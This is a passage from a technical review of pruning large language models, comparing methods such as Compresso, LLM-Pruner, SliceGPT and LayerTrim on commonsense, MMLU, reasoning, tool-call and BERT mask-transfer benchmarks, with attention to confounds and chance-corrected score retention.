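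Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that tuning alone could account for Compresso's 3.9-point gain on BoolQ. They tested LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Without pruning, Vicuna scored 3.4 points higher than LLaMA on BoolQ (76.6% against 73.2%), although its average over seven tests was half a point lower.

The sample outputs in the Compresso paper also show the effects of tuning. When the prompt asks for a vegan dessert, dense LLaMA-7B lists "1 cup of" one ingredient after another until the sample ends. The pruned model writes a proper recipe, but it includes heavy cream, which is not vegan.

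The message about pruning is a second complication, because Compresso puts it before the input in testing as well as in training. Without the message at test time, the 5.4B model's scores change as follows:

| Family | With the prompt | Without it at test time | LLM-Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 60.09 | 56.07 | 59.14 |
| Reading comprehension | 60.35 | 56.52 | 48.92 |
| MMLU | 31.90 | 31.49 | 24.86 |
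| BBH | 31.47 | 30.57 | 28.97 |

Without the prompt, Compresso falls behind LLM-Pruner on commonsense at this size and both smaller ones, and its reading comprehension score drops below the dense model's. Its MMLU score hardly changes, so its advantage over LLM-Pruner on MMLU doesn't depend on the prompt at test time.

Guo and colleagues also trained the model without the prompt and used it only at test time. This did more damage, cutting the commonsense score to 54.14 and MMLU to 26.84. In both experiments, however, the input format changes between training and testing, which would probably hurt the model whatever the prompt's wording. They don't report leaving the prompt out at both stages, which would show whether it helps. An unrelated prompt of the same length would also have been a useful control.

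The choice of training text matters at least as much. Guo and colleagues repeated the pruning to 5.4B parameters with two other datasets. One was 20,000 extracts from the C4 collection of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. The other was 96,000 texts of the same length that LLaMA-7B had generated, each from three random tokens.

| Training text | Commonsense | Reading comprehension | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
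| C4 | 56.41 | 52.78 | 22.91 | 28.69 |
| Self-generated text | 58.62 | 55.18 | 27.89 | 29.65 |
| GPT-4 instructions | 60.09 | 60.35 | 31.90 | 31.47 |

With C4, Compresso scores at chance level on MMLU and below LLM-Pruner on commonsense and BBH, so much of its advantage comes from the data rather than from learning the masks. Self-generated text gives an MMLU score 5 points higher than C4 does, even though it contains no knowledge that the dense model lacked and no practice at following instructions. It may match what LLaMA-7B learned in training better than web pages do. But the self-generated set was also almost five times as large, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text's source from the effect of its amount.

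### LLM-Pruner on its own benchmarks

LLM-Pruner does better in its own paper than in the Compresso comparison, partly because the paper reports several versions of the importance score. At a 20% pruning ratio, its best LLaMA-7B model averages 60.07% on seven tests after recovery training, compared with 63.25% for the dense model. The pruned model therefore keeps 94.97% of the dense model's average, the paper's headline figure. Corrected for chance, it keeps 88%, up from 77% before recovery training. BoolQ is again the weak point. The version with the best average scores 59.4% on it before recovery training, which is below the 62% from always giving the more common answer, and 69.5% afterwards.

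Comparing Vicuna-7B with LLaMA-7B helps show what recovery training contributes. Both average 56.8% after 20% pruning. Training on about 50,000 instruction examples then adds 3.3 points to LLaMA's score but only 0.9 to Vicuna's, because Vicuna had already been trained to follow instructions and had less to gain. This is only one comparison, but it supports the suspicion that part of an untuned model's "recovery" is new learning. The final chance-corrected retention is 82% for Vicuna and 88% for LLaMA.

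Larger models of the same generation lose less. LLaMA-13B keeps 97% of its margin at a 20% pruning ratio after recovery training. LLaMA-7B with half its parameters removed averages 48.9% and keeps 48% of its original margin. Ma and colleagues call this a large loss and also mention occasional incoherent or repetitive text.

### Newer models lose more

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, avoid the problem of an untuned baseline. Their dense model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B already instruction-tuned on Tulu 3, a public dataset. They used the same dataset for calibration and recovery training, so the pruned models learned from no instructions that the dense model hadn't been trained on. The table gives averages on the seven tests that Ma and colleagues used, with chance-corrected retention in brackets. SliceGPT uses principal component analysis to find and remove the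 directions in which a layer's values vary least. Shortened-Taylor removes the layers whose weights have the smallest estimated effect on the loss.

| Method | What it removes | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | Nothing | 74.18 | 74.18 | 74.18 |
| LLM-Pruner | Heads and neurons | 62.18 (69%) | 50.11 (37%) | 40.97 (14%) |
| SliceGPT | Hidden dimensions | 66.69 (81%) | 52.86 (45%) | 42.64 (18%) |
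| ShortGPT | Layers | 66.35 (80%) | 56.14 (53%) | 41.53 (15%) |
| Shortened-Taylor | Layers | 68.96 (86%) | 58.97 (60%) | 43.47 (20%) |

At the same 20% pruning ratio, LLM-Pruner keeps 88% of LLaMA-7B's margin, 82% of Vicuna's and 69% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The fairer baseline explains some of the drop from LLaMA-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, but Vicuna was also instruction-tuned and still kept more of its margin than Llama-3.1-8B.

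No pruned model in the table beats the dense model's BoolQ score by more than a few hundredths of a point, which is further reason to attribute Compresso's gain to tuning. BoolQ scores can still survive pruning very well. SliceGPT at 20% scores 82.29%, against 82.26% for the dense model, even though it loses about 12 points on both sets of ARC science questions. At 60%, every pruned model in the table scores at most about two points above the common-answer rate.

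Lee, Byeon and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging KV Similarity for Online Structured Pruning in LLMs*, compare more models, this time without recovery training. Their own method skips attention calculations while the model runs, without removing any weights. Of the three methods they compare it with, Probe Pruning also decides what to leave out while the model runs, so the relevant results are those for SlimGPT and FLAP. The table shows the average score on the same seven tests at a 20% pruning ratio.

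| Model | Dense | SlimGPT | FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 66.88 | 64.27 (92%) | 63.10 (88%) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 69.51 | 67.43 (94%) | 66.89 (92%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 70.39 | 62.76 (78%) | 55.75 (58%) |
| Mistral-7B | 71.40 | 55.51 (55%) | 57.72 (62%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 72.66 | 47.61 (32%) | Did not run |

The newer LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B score higher than LLaMA-2-7B before pruning but lower afterwards, so their larger losses aren't due only to their higher starting scores. Larger size doesn't prevent these losses either, since Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 does worst of all.

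One possible reason is that newer models make fuller use of their weights. LLaMA-7B was trained on about one trillion tokens and LLaMA-3-8B on about 15 trillion, so fewer of the newer model's units may be redundant. Another possibility is that the pruning software suits the older design better. In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, several query heads share one set of keys and values, while every head in LLaMA-2-7B has its own. FLAP's failure to run on Phi-4 shows that compatibility can be a problem. None of these experiments tests the two explanations separately.

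### MMLU on newer models

Lee and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU without examples in the prompt. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B at a 20% ratio cuts its score from 40.8% to 30.4% with SlimGPT and 30.6% with FLAP, leaving about a third of its margin over guessing. On the commonsense tests, the same methods keep around nine-tenths of that model's margin. LLaMA-2-13B holds up better on MMLU, keeping about four-fifths of its margin at 20% and one-fifth at 50%.

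Lee and colleagues' tables mistakenly give LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the same dense scores as LLaMA-2-7B, down to the individual subject groups. The dense average of 40.8% makes LLaMA-3-8B look better after pruning with SlimGPT, at 47.4%, than before. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger) reports 61.4% for the dense instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the true baseline is probably far above 40.8%. Its model and test set-up differ too much from Lee and colleagues' to calculate how much of the score survives pruning.

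The pruned LLaMA-3-8B scores may also be wrong. For both methods at 20% pruning, they are within 1.6 points of the LLaMA-2-13B scores in all four subject groups. This could be a coincidence, but FLAP lowers commonsense scores far more for LLaMA-3-8B than for LLaMA-2-13B, so one would expect their MMLU scores to differ too.

Some pruned models do no better on MMLU than guessing, which would score about 25%, so the loss is clear even without a baseline. At a 20% pruning ratio, SlimGPT leaves Mistral-7B with 22.8% and Phi-4 with 23.5%, while FLAP leaves Mistral-7B a little above guessing, with 29.9%. At 50%, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B all score below 25% with both methods.

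### Wider tests, and layers against width

The tests in this literature are few and similar, which makes it easy to overstate how well pruning works. *Rethinking the Value of Training-Free Structured Pruning of LLMs* (Lele, Chavan and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated depth and width pruning without recovery training on a broader range of tasks, datasets and types of input. Performance hardly fell on some tasks but deteriorated significantly on others, even at low pruning ratios. The paper attributes the more favourable earlier findings to selective benchmarking, which can miss differences like the gap between commonsense and MMLU scores in the results above.

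Lele and colleagues also found that removing whole layers (depth pruning) usually preserved task performance better than width pruning, even though width pruning can choose much smaller units. The commonsense results from Ding and colleagues mostly agree. Their best depth method beats the best width method by 2.3 points at a 20% pruning ratio and by 6.1 points at 40%. The choice of layers still matters, since a depth method that ranks layers by their effect on perplexity scores 64.49% at the 20% ratio, below SliceGPT. For writing and long reasoning, Ding and colleagues found that width pruning did better.

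Complicated methods for choosing which layers to remove may be unnecessary. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, which used thousands of GPU hours, reports that removing the final layers and then training the last three remaining layers and the output matrix beat existing methods on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-70B. The advantage ranged from about 2% to 19%, depending on the model and the competing method. Because this method changes both the choice of layers and the recovery training, its success doesn't show that the final layers are the best ones to remove.

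*A Deeper Look at Depth Pruning of LLMs* examines more careful scores based on the Shapley value, which averages a block's contribution over different combinations of the other blocks. Choosing which blocks to remove this way could improve performance on one task while reducing it on another, because the blocks' ranking differed between tasks.

### At what ratio does each family break?

We can reasonably say a score breaks when the pruned model loses half of the dense model's margin over guessing. The following ranges are for results with little or no retraining.

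| Family | Older models (LLaMA and LLaMA-2) | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | About 50% for 7B models, and above 50% for LLaMA-2-13B | Between 40% and 60% with the best layer removal on Llama-3.1-8B, but below 20% for Phi-4 with SlimGPT |
| Reading comprehension | Below 20% on BoolQ with LLM-Pruner, and above 33% with Compresso | On BoolQ with Llama-3.1-8B, below 20% for LLM-Pruner and ShortGPT, and between 40% and 60% for SliceGPT and Shortened-Taylor |
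| MMLU | Below 20% for most 7B results, between 20% and 26% with Compresso, and between 20% and 50% for LLaMA-2-13B | Below 20% for Mistral-7B and Phi-4 with SlimGPT |
| BBH | Around 20% with LLM-Pruner and 33% with Compresso, if guessing earns 25% | No comparable result |

The commonsense row includes BoolQ wherever the original average did. The BoolQ entries count the common-answer rate of 62% as zero.

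A smaller cut can leave commonsense scores nearly unchanged. In work that *A Deeper Look at Depth Pruning of LLMs* builds on, researchers removed 10% of the blocks from LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B without a significant loss on the tasks they tested. Significant losses on Mistral-7B therefore seem to start between 10% and 20%, although the methods and tasks differ.

Extensive retraining can change the order in which the benchmark families fail. Von Rad and colleagues tested two Minitron models, which NVIDIA made by removing half of LLaMA-3.1-8B and training the remainder to imitate the original model. The version with fewer layers scores 60.9% on MMLU, compared with 61.4% for the dense model. It keeps 99% of the dense model's margin on MMLU, 82% on HellaSwag and 72% on the harder ARC questions. MMLU fails early when a model gets little or no retraining, but this result shows that it doesn't always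 fail first. Both Minitron models still lose much of their ability at multi-step mathematics.

### How far can comparisons between pruned models be trusted?

Many of the differences between pruning methods are small. At 5.4B parameters, Compresso beats LLM-Pruner by about one point on the commonsense tests. It leads by roughly four points on StoryCloze and OpenBookQA but trails by about two on PIQA and ARC-Easy, so a different choice of tests could reverse the order. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores.

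Ye and Zhang (2026), in *PruneShift*, examine a related problem, which is how to tell whether an importance score really leads to good pruning decisions. Researchers often check a score by pruning a model in many random ways and measuring how well the score predicts the resulting losses. But pruning uses only the option with the best score. Suppose the score ranks 100 pruned models perfectly except that it swaps the best two. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings is then

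1 − 12 / (N × (N² − 1)) = 0.99999, with N = 100

The method still picks the second-best model, and the correlation does not limit how much worse that model is than the best one. Searching for the lowest predicted loss is also especially likely to find options whose loss the score underestimates.

Ye and Zhang tested this with four experiments on small, older models, including one directly about transfer between reading tasks. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, to choose which heads and neurons to remove from BERT and RoBERTa, then tested the pruned models on 388 textbook passages. In 20 comparisons with fixed alternatives that also came from the SQuAD data, the scoring methods' choices did better in 7 and worse in 6, and the other 7 were inconclusive.

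A second experiment used 1,024 passages from Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, to choose the best of 128 pruned models, then compared it with a fixed alternative on 1,024 new passages. The chosen model had the better average in all four settings, but only one difference was large enough to rule out chance. The confidence intervals extended about 10 percentage points either way. They are deliberately conservative, but their width shows that a firm conclusion can require more than 1,024 test passages.

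A controlled experiment on recognising duplicate questions varied which pruned models the researchers used to check the score. When the check gave less weight to the models the method would choose between, the largest prediction error rose and the final choice was worse in all 16 planned comparisons.

The last experiment applied OSSCAR, a method designed to reproduce each layer's output, to OPT-125M. Its predictions of layer error were more accurate near the options it selected than among random ones in 68 of 75 comparisons, but this was not enough to produce a better language model. When Ye and Zhang measured next-token loss on new documents, the options OSSCAR selected didn't clearly beat fixed alternatives in any of 25 comparisons, and did worse in one.

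These experiments don't include MMLU, BBH or any model of the size discussed above, so they can't show which published rankings are wrong, but they are a reason to distrust rankings based on a one-point difference. The drop to chance accuracy on MMLU is much larger than one point, and it appears with three pruning methods and several models.

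## Which abilities fail while the usual scores still look sound?

A pruned model can lose the ability to recall a fact or finish a long calculation while its perplexity and average multiple-choice scores stay close to the dense model's.

### Perplexity and factual recall

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) were among the first to show that pruned models can lose abilities while the usual scores still look sound, in *Compressing LLMs*. They ran a set of tests they had assembled, LLM-KICK, on Vicuna models after unstructured and N:M pruning, with no retraining. They counted a pruned model as matching the dense one if it kept at least 95% of the dense model's performance.

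Perplexity barely changed until pruning had removed between 45% and 60% of the weights. Performance fell earlier on trivia questions from FreebaseQA, which the model has to answer in its own words. Some pruned models matched the dense one with 20–25% of the weights removed, but none did at 30–35%. N:M patterns cut performance, sometimes by half or more.

Perplexity can stay almost unchanged when pruning damages factual recall, because it is averaged over all tokens and few of them depend on a particular fact. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token text depend on recalling facts, and pruning makes each of them ten times less likely. The average cross-entropy rises by 10 × ln 10 / 1,000, or 0.023, so a perplexity of 10 rises to only 10.2.

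MMLU scores fell less abruptly than trivia scores because, according to Jaiswal and colleagues, choosing an answer is easier than producing one. The models also did much better when the prompt included documents containing the answer, with Vicuna-7B matching its dense version up to about 40% sparsity and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Summaries of news articles held up well, though less so for long articles. The damage was greatest where the model had to supply the facts itself. In open conversation, pruned models matched their dense versions only up to about 25% sparsity, and their answers became more repetitive.

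### Removing layers changes which scores fall first

In the width-pruning results above, commonsense scores held up after cuts that brought MMLU close to chance, as in Compresso's smallest model. Gromov and colleagues found that abilities failed in a different order under structured depth pruning. They removed blocks of deep layers from Llama-2-70B and then trained the model briefly on web text. Its MMLU and BoolQ scores stayed close to the dense model's until 40–50% of the 80 layers were gone, then dropped sharply to chance. Scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed.

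Perplexity was a poor guide here too. After retraining, next-token loss rose slowly and steadily with the number of removed layers and didn't jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed.

Gromov and colleagues considered two possible reasons why pruning lowered GSM8K scores but not MMLU scores. Deep layers might be important for reasoning, or they might be important whenever a model writes many tokens before answering. To separate the two, they had the model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer. This lowered the dense model's score from about 69% to 43%, but the score again held steady over a range of pruning ratios, so writing a longer answer was not enough to cause the failure. They tentatively concluded that the earlier layers store and retrieve knowledge, while the deeper ones handle more complex computation.

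This would explain the reversed order. LLM-Pruner and Compresso delete heads and neurons throughout most of the network, whereas removing a deep block leaves the early layers intact.

Differences in model size or scoring could also explain it. Llama-2-70B is ten times larger than the models in the width-pruning experiments and may have more capacity to spare. Many small shifts in probability can change which HellaSwag continuation scores highest, while an MMLU answer stays right as long as the correct letter remains more probable than the other three. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

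Results from Ding and colleagues give reason to doubt that removing layers spares knowledge in general. They tested their instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. The table shows its scores after structured pruning and recovery training. Shortened-PPL removes the layers whose absence raises perplexity least. The HumanEval score is the share of programming tasks the model solves in at least one of ten attempts.

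| Method and pruning ratio | Commonsense average | PopQA | TruthfulQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 74.18 | 29.44 | 46.78 | 84.22 |
| Shortened-Taylor (layers), 20% | 68.96 | 15.31 | 45.47 | 80.63 |
| Shortened-PPL (layers), 20% | 64.49 | 21.55 | 36.00 | 42.77 |
| SliceGPT (width), 20% | 66.69 | 10.77 | 44.74 | 74.71 |
| LLM-Pruner (width), 20% | 62.18 | 15.16 | 42.62 | 57.29 |
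| ShortGPT (layers), 60% | 41.53 | 5.69 | 47.10 | 0.00 |

At a 20% pruning ratio, Shortened-Taylor keeps 86% of the original model's margin over guessing on commonsense tasks, but only 52% of its PopQA score. SliceGPT keeps 81% of the margin and 37% of the PopQA score. These results repeat the LLM-KICK pattern with structured pruning, even after retraining. The choice of layers affects which ability suffers, since Shortened-PPL keeps 73% of the PopQA score but only half of the HumanEval score.

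The TruthfulQA results show that a multiple-choice score can reveal little about a model's abilities. After ShortGPT removes 60% of its parameters, the model scores zero on HumanEval but slightly higher than the dense model on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers on a supplied list, and a model that can barely tell true answers from false ones seems to score about as well as the dense model.

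### Choosing the right answer without writing it

*The Benchmark Illusion* tests whether pruning removes an answer from a model or only makes it harder to produce. The main experiment uses unstructured pruning with Wanda to set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero. The model answers each question twice, once without options and once with four options scored by probability. The researchers keep only the questions that the unpruned model answers correctly in both formats, so that any later failure comes from pruning.

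The test uses TyDiQA questions about short passages, 200 in each of nine languages. Using several languages gives a wide range of damage from a single pruning run. Accuracy on open answers falls by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

Of the questions that the dense model got right in both multiple-choice and open-answer form, 28% became recognition-only, meaning that the pruned model still picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. The share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Two other models also had high shares, with 39% for Mistral-7B and 50% for Phi-3-mini. In the Qwen3 family, only the 8B and 14B models showed a clear gap between the formats. The smaller ones lost at least as much accuracy on multiple choice as on open answers.

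In recognition-only cases, the right answer was usually close to the top of the model's predictions. Its first token had a median rank of 3.5, compared with 17 for questions that the dense model had already failed. Greedy decoding takes the top token, so even a fall from first to second place loses the answer. After pruning, greedy accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the dense and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic.

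These results are weak evidence about stored knowledge, because the prompt included the passage containing the answer. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so a model could often find the right one just by favouring options with words from the passage. Using wrong options spelled similarly to the right answer made little difference, but those also came from other questions.

Open answers are also marked strictly, since the output must contain the reference answer. In the Azores example, the pruned model got no credit for "the 15th century", although this is consistent with the dense model's correct answer, "Around 1427". Some failures may therefore be vaguer or differently worded answers rather than wrong ones, which would help explain why a single worked example repairs so many of them.

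### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Ding and colleagues made one by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. They pruned both this model and the instruction-tuned model in the table above, which come from the same Llama-3.1-8B base. The next table gives the average fall in raw scores, as a percentage of the dense model's score.

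| Model and tasks | Layers, 20% | Width, 20% | Layers, 40% | Width, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, commonsense | 10% | 13% | 25% | 31% |
| Instruction-tuned, generation tasks | 23% | 22% | 56% | 42% |
| Reasoning, maths, code and science | 44% | 50% | 85% | 78% |

Correcting for guessing would roughly double the first figure, to about 20%, but that is still less than half the loss on reasoning tasks. The clearest result is for MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems on which the dense reasoning model scores 71.8%. At a 20% pruning ratio, the methods that permanently remove weights reduce its score to 49–60%. At 40%, SliceGPT reduces it to 29% and every other method reduces it to less than 5%.

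One likely reason is that small errors build up. If a solution takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it completes 82% of such solutions without a mistake. At 99.5% per step, it completes only 37%. Real models can notice and correct their mistakes, so the true effect is probably milder. Llama-2-70B may have stayed accurate on step-by-step MMLU answers after layer removal because those answers were too short for many errors to accumulate.

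The experiment can't show that reasoning models are more fragile than instruction-tuned ones, because the two models were evaluated on different tests. The reasoning tests were also much harder, and the dense model solved only 20% of the problems on one and 10% on another.

Ding and colleagues conclude that when pruning is severe, keeping a model's depth is more important than keeping its width. The evidence comes almost entirely from SliceGPT. LLM-Pruner, the other width method, averages 4.7% on the reasoning tasks at a 40% pruning ratio, which is within the 3.3–8.5% range of the methods that remove layers.

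Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, examined more closely which parts to spare. They pruned three reasoning models without retraining, removing as many parameters as seven or nine of their 40 layers contain, which is about 16% or 20% of Qwen3-14B. Models pruned with the three methods that reduce the number of layers all scored zero on AIME, a difficult American maths contest for school students.

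LayerTrim is a structured pruning method that leaves attention and the number of layers unchanged. It finds the layers that change their input least and removes only feed-forward neurons from them. At the larger cut, Qwen3-14B averaged 65% over five tests, compared with 77% for the unpruned model. Hard maths could still lose the most accuracy, even though the calibration text consisted of reasoning about AIME problems. Magistral-Small fell from 57% to 19% on the 2025 AIME, but only from 94% to 76% on the HumanEval coding test.

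Lim and colleagues tested the importance of attention by removing about 1.5 billion parameters from different parts of Qwen3-14B. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of advanced science.

| What they removed | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 62.2 | 55.4 |
| Feed-forward neurons, with a quarter of the cut from attention | 43.3 | 53.2 |
| Whole feed-forward blocks | 0.0 | 17.5 |
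| Parts of the attention block in every layer | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Whole attention blocks | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows make attention look more important than it is. Attention has only about 2.5 billion parameters, so removing 1.5 billion cuts it by about 60%, while removing the same number from the feed-forward weights cuts them by about 14%. The second row is a fairer test because it removes 15% of attention and 11% of the feed-forward weights. The model then scores 19 points lower on AIME than it does with only neurons trimmed, but only 2 points lower on GPQA-Diamond.

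Long calculations may depend on attention because the model has to look back at earlier steps. In line with this, Lim and colleagues found that pruning only neurons best preserved the model's pattern of attention to earlier tokens, including those more than 16,000 positions back.

### Reasoning that doesn't stop

A pruned reasoning model can also find the right answer but never give it. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied unstructured pruning to several reasoning models, including two that DeepSeek made from Qwen. They allowed 16,384 tokens per response and counted a response as correct only if the model committed to a final answer.

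Of the harder MATH-500 problems that the dense 7B model had solved, the pruned model still solved 92% at 50% sparsity but only 78% at 60%. Unfinished responses accounted for almost all of the extra failures, rising from 4% to 17%, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished responses already contained the correct answer, typically after about 2,100 tokens. On AIME problems at 50% sparsity, raising the token limit to 65,536 cut unfinished responses from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy hardly changed.

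Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned model the dense model's correct reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to the marker that ends the reasoning. At 60% sparsity, this probability was above 0.9 at the point where the dense model had stopped, so the pruned model could still recognise a good place to stop. But when it wrote its own text, it followed one repetitive paragraph with another in 33% of cases, compared with 3% for the dense model. At 70% sparsity, the probability of the stopping marker fell to about 0.04, so the model had largely lost the ability to recognise where to stop.

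Failing to stop explains only part of the lost accuracy. If the 41% figure also holds for the problems the dense model solved, stopping in time would recover about 7 of the 22 percentage points lost at 60% sparsity. Nguyen and colleagues also tried pushing the model towards finishing its responses by adding a vector to its activations. For the 14B model at 60% sparsity, this raised the average over three benchmarks from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the dense model. Many responses still didn't finish, so a better correction might recover more.

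Structured pruning can produce similar loops. Lim and colleagues tested Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA-Diamond and found that, after pruning with FLAP, 70% of its responses reached the token limit and 49% were highly repetitive. With LayerTrim, the figures were 24% and 22%. After pruning with LaCo, which merges layers, every response reached the limit, but none met the test for repetition because the model wrote incoherent fragments.

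### What repeated sampling recovers

A lower score on a single attempt can mean that a model can no longer solve some problems, or that it solves them less often. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, tried to separate the two by sampling up to 2,048 answers to each maths problem and usually 512 to each programming problem. They used structured pruning with no recovery training. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

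pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 512.

The best results came from removing experts, which are the alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer of a mixture-of-experts model. The model uses only a few of them for each token. After losing half their experts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 93% of its single-attempt accuracy on average and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 76%, but at the largest sample sizes both slightly exceeded their original pass@k.

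After pruning removed 80% of its experts, the Qwen model solved 235 of the 272 problems in the Minerva maths set, up from 226. It solved 23 problems that the original model had failed, but failed 14 that the original had solved. Differences in grading make the size of the overall gain uncertain.

Other kinds of structured pruning did much worse. Halving the width of the feed-forward blocks left the two models with 48% and 19% of their original pass@k, and removing half the layers left 9% and 5%. The pruned models had either lost much of their ability to solve these problems or solved many of them too rarely for a correct answer to appear in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

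A high pass@k is also weak evidence of mathematical ability when k is this large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program picking answers at random from that range would solve 87% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Pruned models don't guess evenly over the range, and some never got an answer right, but luck could still explain some of the rare successes. Song and Zheng acknowledge that invalid reasoning can lead to a correct final answer.

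Programming problems are better evidence, because a program has to pass tests. One comparison used 14 LiveCodeBench problems, chosen for their longer answers from those GLM-4.7-Flash had solved at least 90% of the time. After pruning removed 30% of the model's feed-forward width, its single-attempt accuracy on these problems fell from 96% to 30%, but it still solved each one at least once in 512 attempts. Over the whole benchmark, it kept only 59% of its original pass@512. Less frequent success therefore explains the losses on only some problems.

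Song and Zheng also tested whether pruning makes every problem harder by the same factor. If it did, the average accuracy of the Qwen model with 40% of its feed-forward width removed would imply a pass@k of 92% on AIME. The measured pass@k was 63%, so pruning must have affected some problems far more than others.

The extra attempts can take a lot of computation. To reach 90% of the original Qwen model's AIME coverage, the original needed 20 attempts per problem and the version with half its experts removed needed 22. The version with 80% removed needed 1,319 and generated about 60 times as many tokens. Extra attempts also help only if the correct answer can be recognised, for example by running a program's tests.

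The same experiments give further evidence that failing to stop isn't the main problem after layers are removed. When Song and Zheng raised the response limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, AIME accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the Qwen model with 30% of its experts removed but stayed near 0.4% for the version with 30% of its layers removed.

### Tool calls

AI agents use outside software by writing structured requests, such as a function name and its arguments. The software that runs the model often blocks any token that would break the required format, so even a badly damaged model can produce requests that look valid.

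In *SKIM*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) pruned several Qwen3.5 models with structured methods and then trained them to imitate the dense versions. With the format enforced, most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong tool or giving the wrong arguments. On BFCL-v3, a test of function calls, the dense 9B model scores 92.0%. After pruning with SlimGPT, it scores 86.4% at 25% sparsity and 59.1% at 50%. The sparsity percentages cover only the parts of the model that the methods can prune, so 50% sparsity removes about a third of all parameters.

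Enforcing the output format can hide a pruned model's complete failure to write requests unaided. Choi and colleagues' method, SKIM, deliberately reserves little of the model's capacity for brackets, field names and other text that the format already fixes. Qwen3.5-2B pruned with SKIM to 25% sparsity scores 80.8% when software enforces the format and 0% when the model has to write the whole request itself.

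A pruned model can also handle single requests well but do poorly on longer tasks. At 10% sparsity, Qwen3.5-2B pruned with FLAP scores 83.8% on BFCL-v3, close to the dense model's 85.9%. But on HotpotQA, where the agent must find and combine several pieces of information, its score falls from 43.6 to 21.6. The recovery training used only single requests, and Choi and colleagues report that training SKIM on complete multi-step sessions closes most of SKIM's own gap on HotpotQA. Much of FLAP's drop therefore probably comes from the recovery data rather than the pruning itself.

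## What happens to other tasks when a model is pruned for one task?

Before large language models, researchers usually pruned a model for one task at a time. They started from BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that Google released in 2018, and trained a separate copy for each task. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) describes pruning as typically aimed at making one of those copies faster. CoFi, a structured method from 2022, trained its masks and the model's weights together on a single dataset. A copy that classified film reviews didn't have to answer questions about Wikipedia, so researchers had little reason to measure whether it could still do other tasks.

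When researchers began pruning large language models in 2023, they warned that task-specific pruning would destroy generality, but they did not measure the damage. They used this warning to argue for broad data.

### Moving masks between tasks in BERT

Chen and colleagues had already tested this directly on BERT, using unstructured pruning. They found a separate mask for each of 11 tasks. Ten were ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the eleventh was BERT's pretraining task of filling in hidden words. For each task they trained BERT, removed the smallest 10% of the remaining weights and reset the others to their pretrained values. They repeated this until they had removed 70% of the weights.

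Each transfer test applied the mask from one task to the pretrained BERT and trained the resulting network on another task. The mask passed if the network scored at least as well as one pruned with the second task's own mask. Only three of the 11 masks passed on more than two other tasks. The pretraining mask passed on all ten, the mask from MNLI (a sentence-pair task) on four, and the mask from SQuAD on three.

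This standard is strict, but if the masks were interchangeable, each would still pass about half the time by chance. Passing on two tasks or fewer therefore suggests a real loss. The loss was often small. With a tolerance of 2.5 points, seven of the 11 masks passed on at least half of the other tasks.

Masks from larger datasets tended to transfer better, while similarity between tasks made no visible difference. But dataset size can't fully explain the pretraining mask's success. When Chen and colleagues limited the pretraining task to 8,576 examples, the number in a grammar test called CoLA, the resulting mask scored 44.2 on CoLA, compared with 39.4 for CoLA's own mask.

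A mask made without task data, by removing the smallest pretrained weights, also did well. It passed on four tasks, as many as MNLI's mask. The ten ordinary masks shared more than 90% of their removed weights, so a small fraction of the weights must account for the poor transfer between them.

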